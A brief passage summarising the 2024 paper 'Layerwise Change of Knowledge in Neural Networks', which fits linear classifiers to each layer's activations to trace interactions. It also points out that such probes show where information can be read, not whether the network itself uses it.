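*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) trains a linear classifier on the activations of each layer of a fixed network and extracts interactions from the classifier's output. Classifiers on early layers had fewer high-order interactions, and classifiers on later layers shared more interactions with the network's final layer. This helps show where the information for an interaction becomes easy to read. But a classifier can use information that the network's later layers ignore, so the result is evidence about the reading condition, not the writing condition.
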